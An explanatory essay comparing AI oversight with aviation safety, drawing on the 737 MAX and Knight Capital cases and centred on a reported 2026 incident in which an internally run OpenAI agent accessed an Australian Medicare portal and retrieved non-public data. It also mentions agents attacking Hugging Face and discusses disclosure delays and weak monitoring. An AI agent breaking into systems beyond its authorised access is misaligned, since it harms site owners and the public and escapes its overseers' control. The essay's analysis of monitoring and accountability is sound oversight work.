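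Stopping an AI system can be easier than grounding a fleet, since a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off everywhere at once. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stopping it can be impossible because anyone with a copy can keep using it. A duty to halt therefore works for hosted models, but the decision whether to stop a downloadable model has to be made before its release.

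Oversight can also fail because a system acts faster than people can respond. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses the MAX alongside the failure of the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012. Knight put new software on seven of its eight servers, and an old, dormant function started running on the eighth. The system sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Ninety-seven automated alerts had gone out before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. A committee with the power to stop trading would have met too late. Systems that act this fast need both automatic limits and a person responsible for halting them.

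### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare site in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

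| Party | What it knew | What it could do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, during the run | That the agent lacked the usual safeguards, but not what it was doing | Restrict its internet access or monitor it live | Up to 19 June |
| OpenAI's security team | What the agent had done | Warn the Australian government | From 12 August at the latest |
| Services Australia, which runs the portal | Nothing of the breach until it read OpenAI's email | Close the gap, and then alert other agencies | From 11 September, though it could have secured the site earlier |
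| The prime minister's office | Nothing | Order an inquiry and inform the public | From about 19 September |

News of the breach took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For roughly the first 54, OpenAI had not noticed the breach. For the next 29, its security team had a record of it, but the company had not told Australia. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government. OpenAI had sent its warning to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises reports in the Guardian, Services Australia told the national cyber security agency on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

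The closest MAX parallel is the notice about the faulty AOA Disagree alert, which Boeing drafted for airlines but never sent. OpenAI did send its notice. Bot Mutiny reports that the company waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account. It later conceded that it should have shared early findings. Both companies put off telling the people affected until they were satisfied that they understood the problem. An early explanation would have helped those people more than a complete one, because Services Australia could have taken the portal offline after a one-sentence warning.

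Reporting laws would have addressed only the middle 29 days. California's 15-day limit, running from 12 August, would have expired on 27 August, and New York's 72-hour limit on 15 August. But New York's limit had not yet taken effect, and the breach probably fell outside California's SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk. Even if SB 53 had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, not Services Australia.

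The longest delay came from poor monitoring. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past training and evaluation runs, which Information Age says numbered in the billions. It began that review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had rated two further incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. A company can't halt an agent or warn its victims while it doesn't know what the agent is doing, so live monitoring of internal agents has to come before most of the other lessons.

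Some security researchers doubt that the agent hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found in archived copies of the site that its own code sent visitors to a guest page that needed no password. On this view, the agent may have followed the site's code, and the files it wrote to the server may have been ordinary chart images. This explanation is less likely given OpenAI's email, which described a way to make the server carry out instructions and said the model had created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI also found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, so the harm was small either way.

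If the portal was badly configured, Services Australia shares responsibility for the breach, but that would not excuse OpenAI's silence. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to government websites and for how it had handled its response. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

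### Where the aviation analogy breaks down

MCAS was a simple function that always did the same thing given the same sensor reading, speed and switch positions. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts such software, which engineers can check systematically against written requirements, with neural networks, whose outputs rest on statistical inference. It cites aviation's software standard, DO-178, as proof that regulators can set measurable safety thresholds for very complex systems.

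On the 737 MAX, MCAS seems to have done what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. Better checking of the code would not have revealed that pilots would react too slowly. AI developers also have difficulty getting requirements right, and they cannot fully predict what their software will do.

MCAS also had one purpose, so Boeing's engineers could list the ways it might fail and rate the severity of each, though they misjudged some. No team could write such a list for a model that drafts contracts, writes software and browses the web. The agent in Australia was doing ordinary research when it broke into the portal. Developers can still test for particular dangers, but an absence of known failures is much weaker evidence of safety for a general-purpose model than for a flight control system. Rare failures also matter more when a model is used so often. If one agent run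 in 100 million went badly wrong, two billion runs would produce about 20 such cases.

Pilots hold licences, train regularly and work for airlines that regulators inspect. AI users have every level of skill, and many did not choose the system and have nobody to report a fault to. Lessons about training and manuals therefore apply best to AI in hospitals, banks and other organisations that can train their staff. For the general public, developers have to build more of the protection into the product.

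Some differences make AI easier to oversee than aircraft. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model through the same test overnight, which no airline could do with its few simulators. A company can also replace a faulty hosted model within hours. And AI companies have studied their own risks in public far more than Boeing did, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that the resignations and policy changes they cite as signs of drift could equally be signs of learning. To distinguish the two, they suggest checking whether a company's safety policies change when new evidence about safety appears, which would indicate learning, or loosen when a competitor releases something, which would indicate drift.

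Accident investigation may be the hardest part of aviation to copy. The NTSB is independent of both the FAA and the manufacturers, and Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI. Investigators of the MAX accidents had flight recorders, wreckage and the legal standing to question Boeing's assumptions. OpenAI has adopted a voluntary system, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, in which it investigates its own models and decides what to disclose. When Martin examined the Medicare breach in late September, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's activity logs, so outside researchers were using old copies of the website to try to work out what the agent had done.
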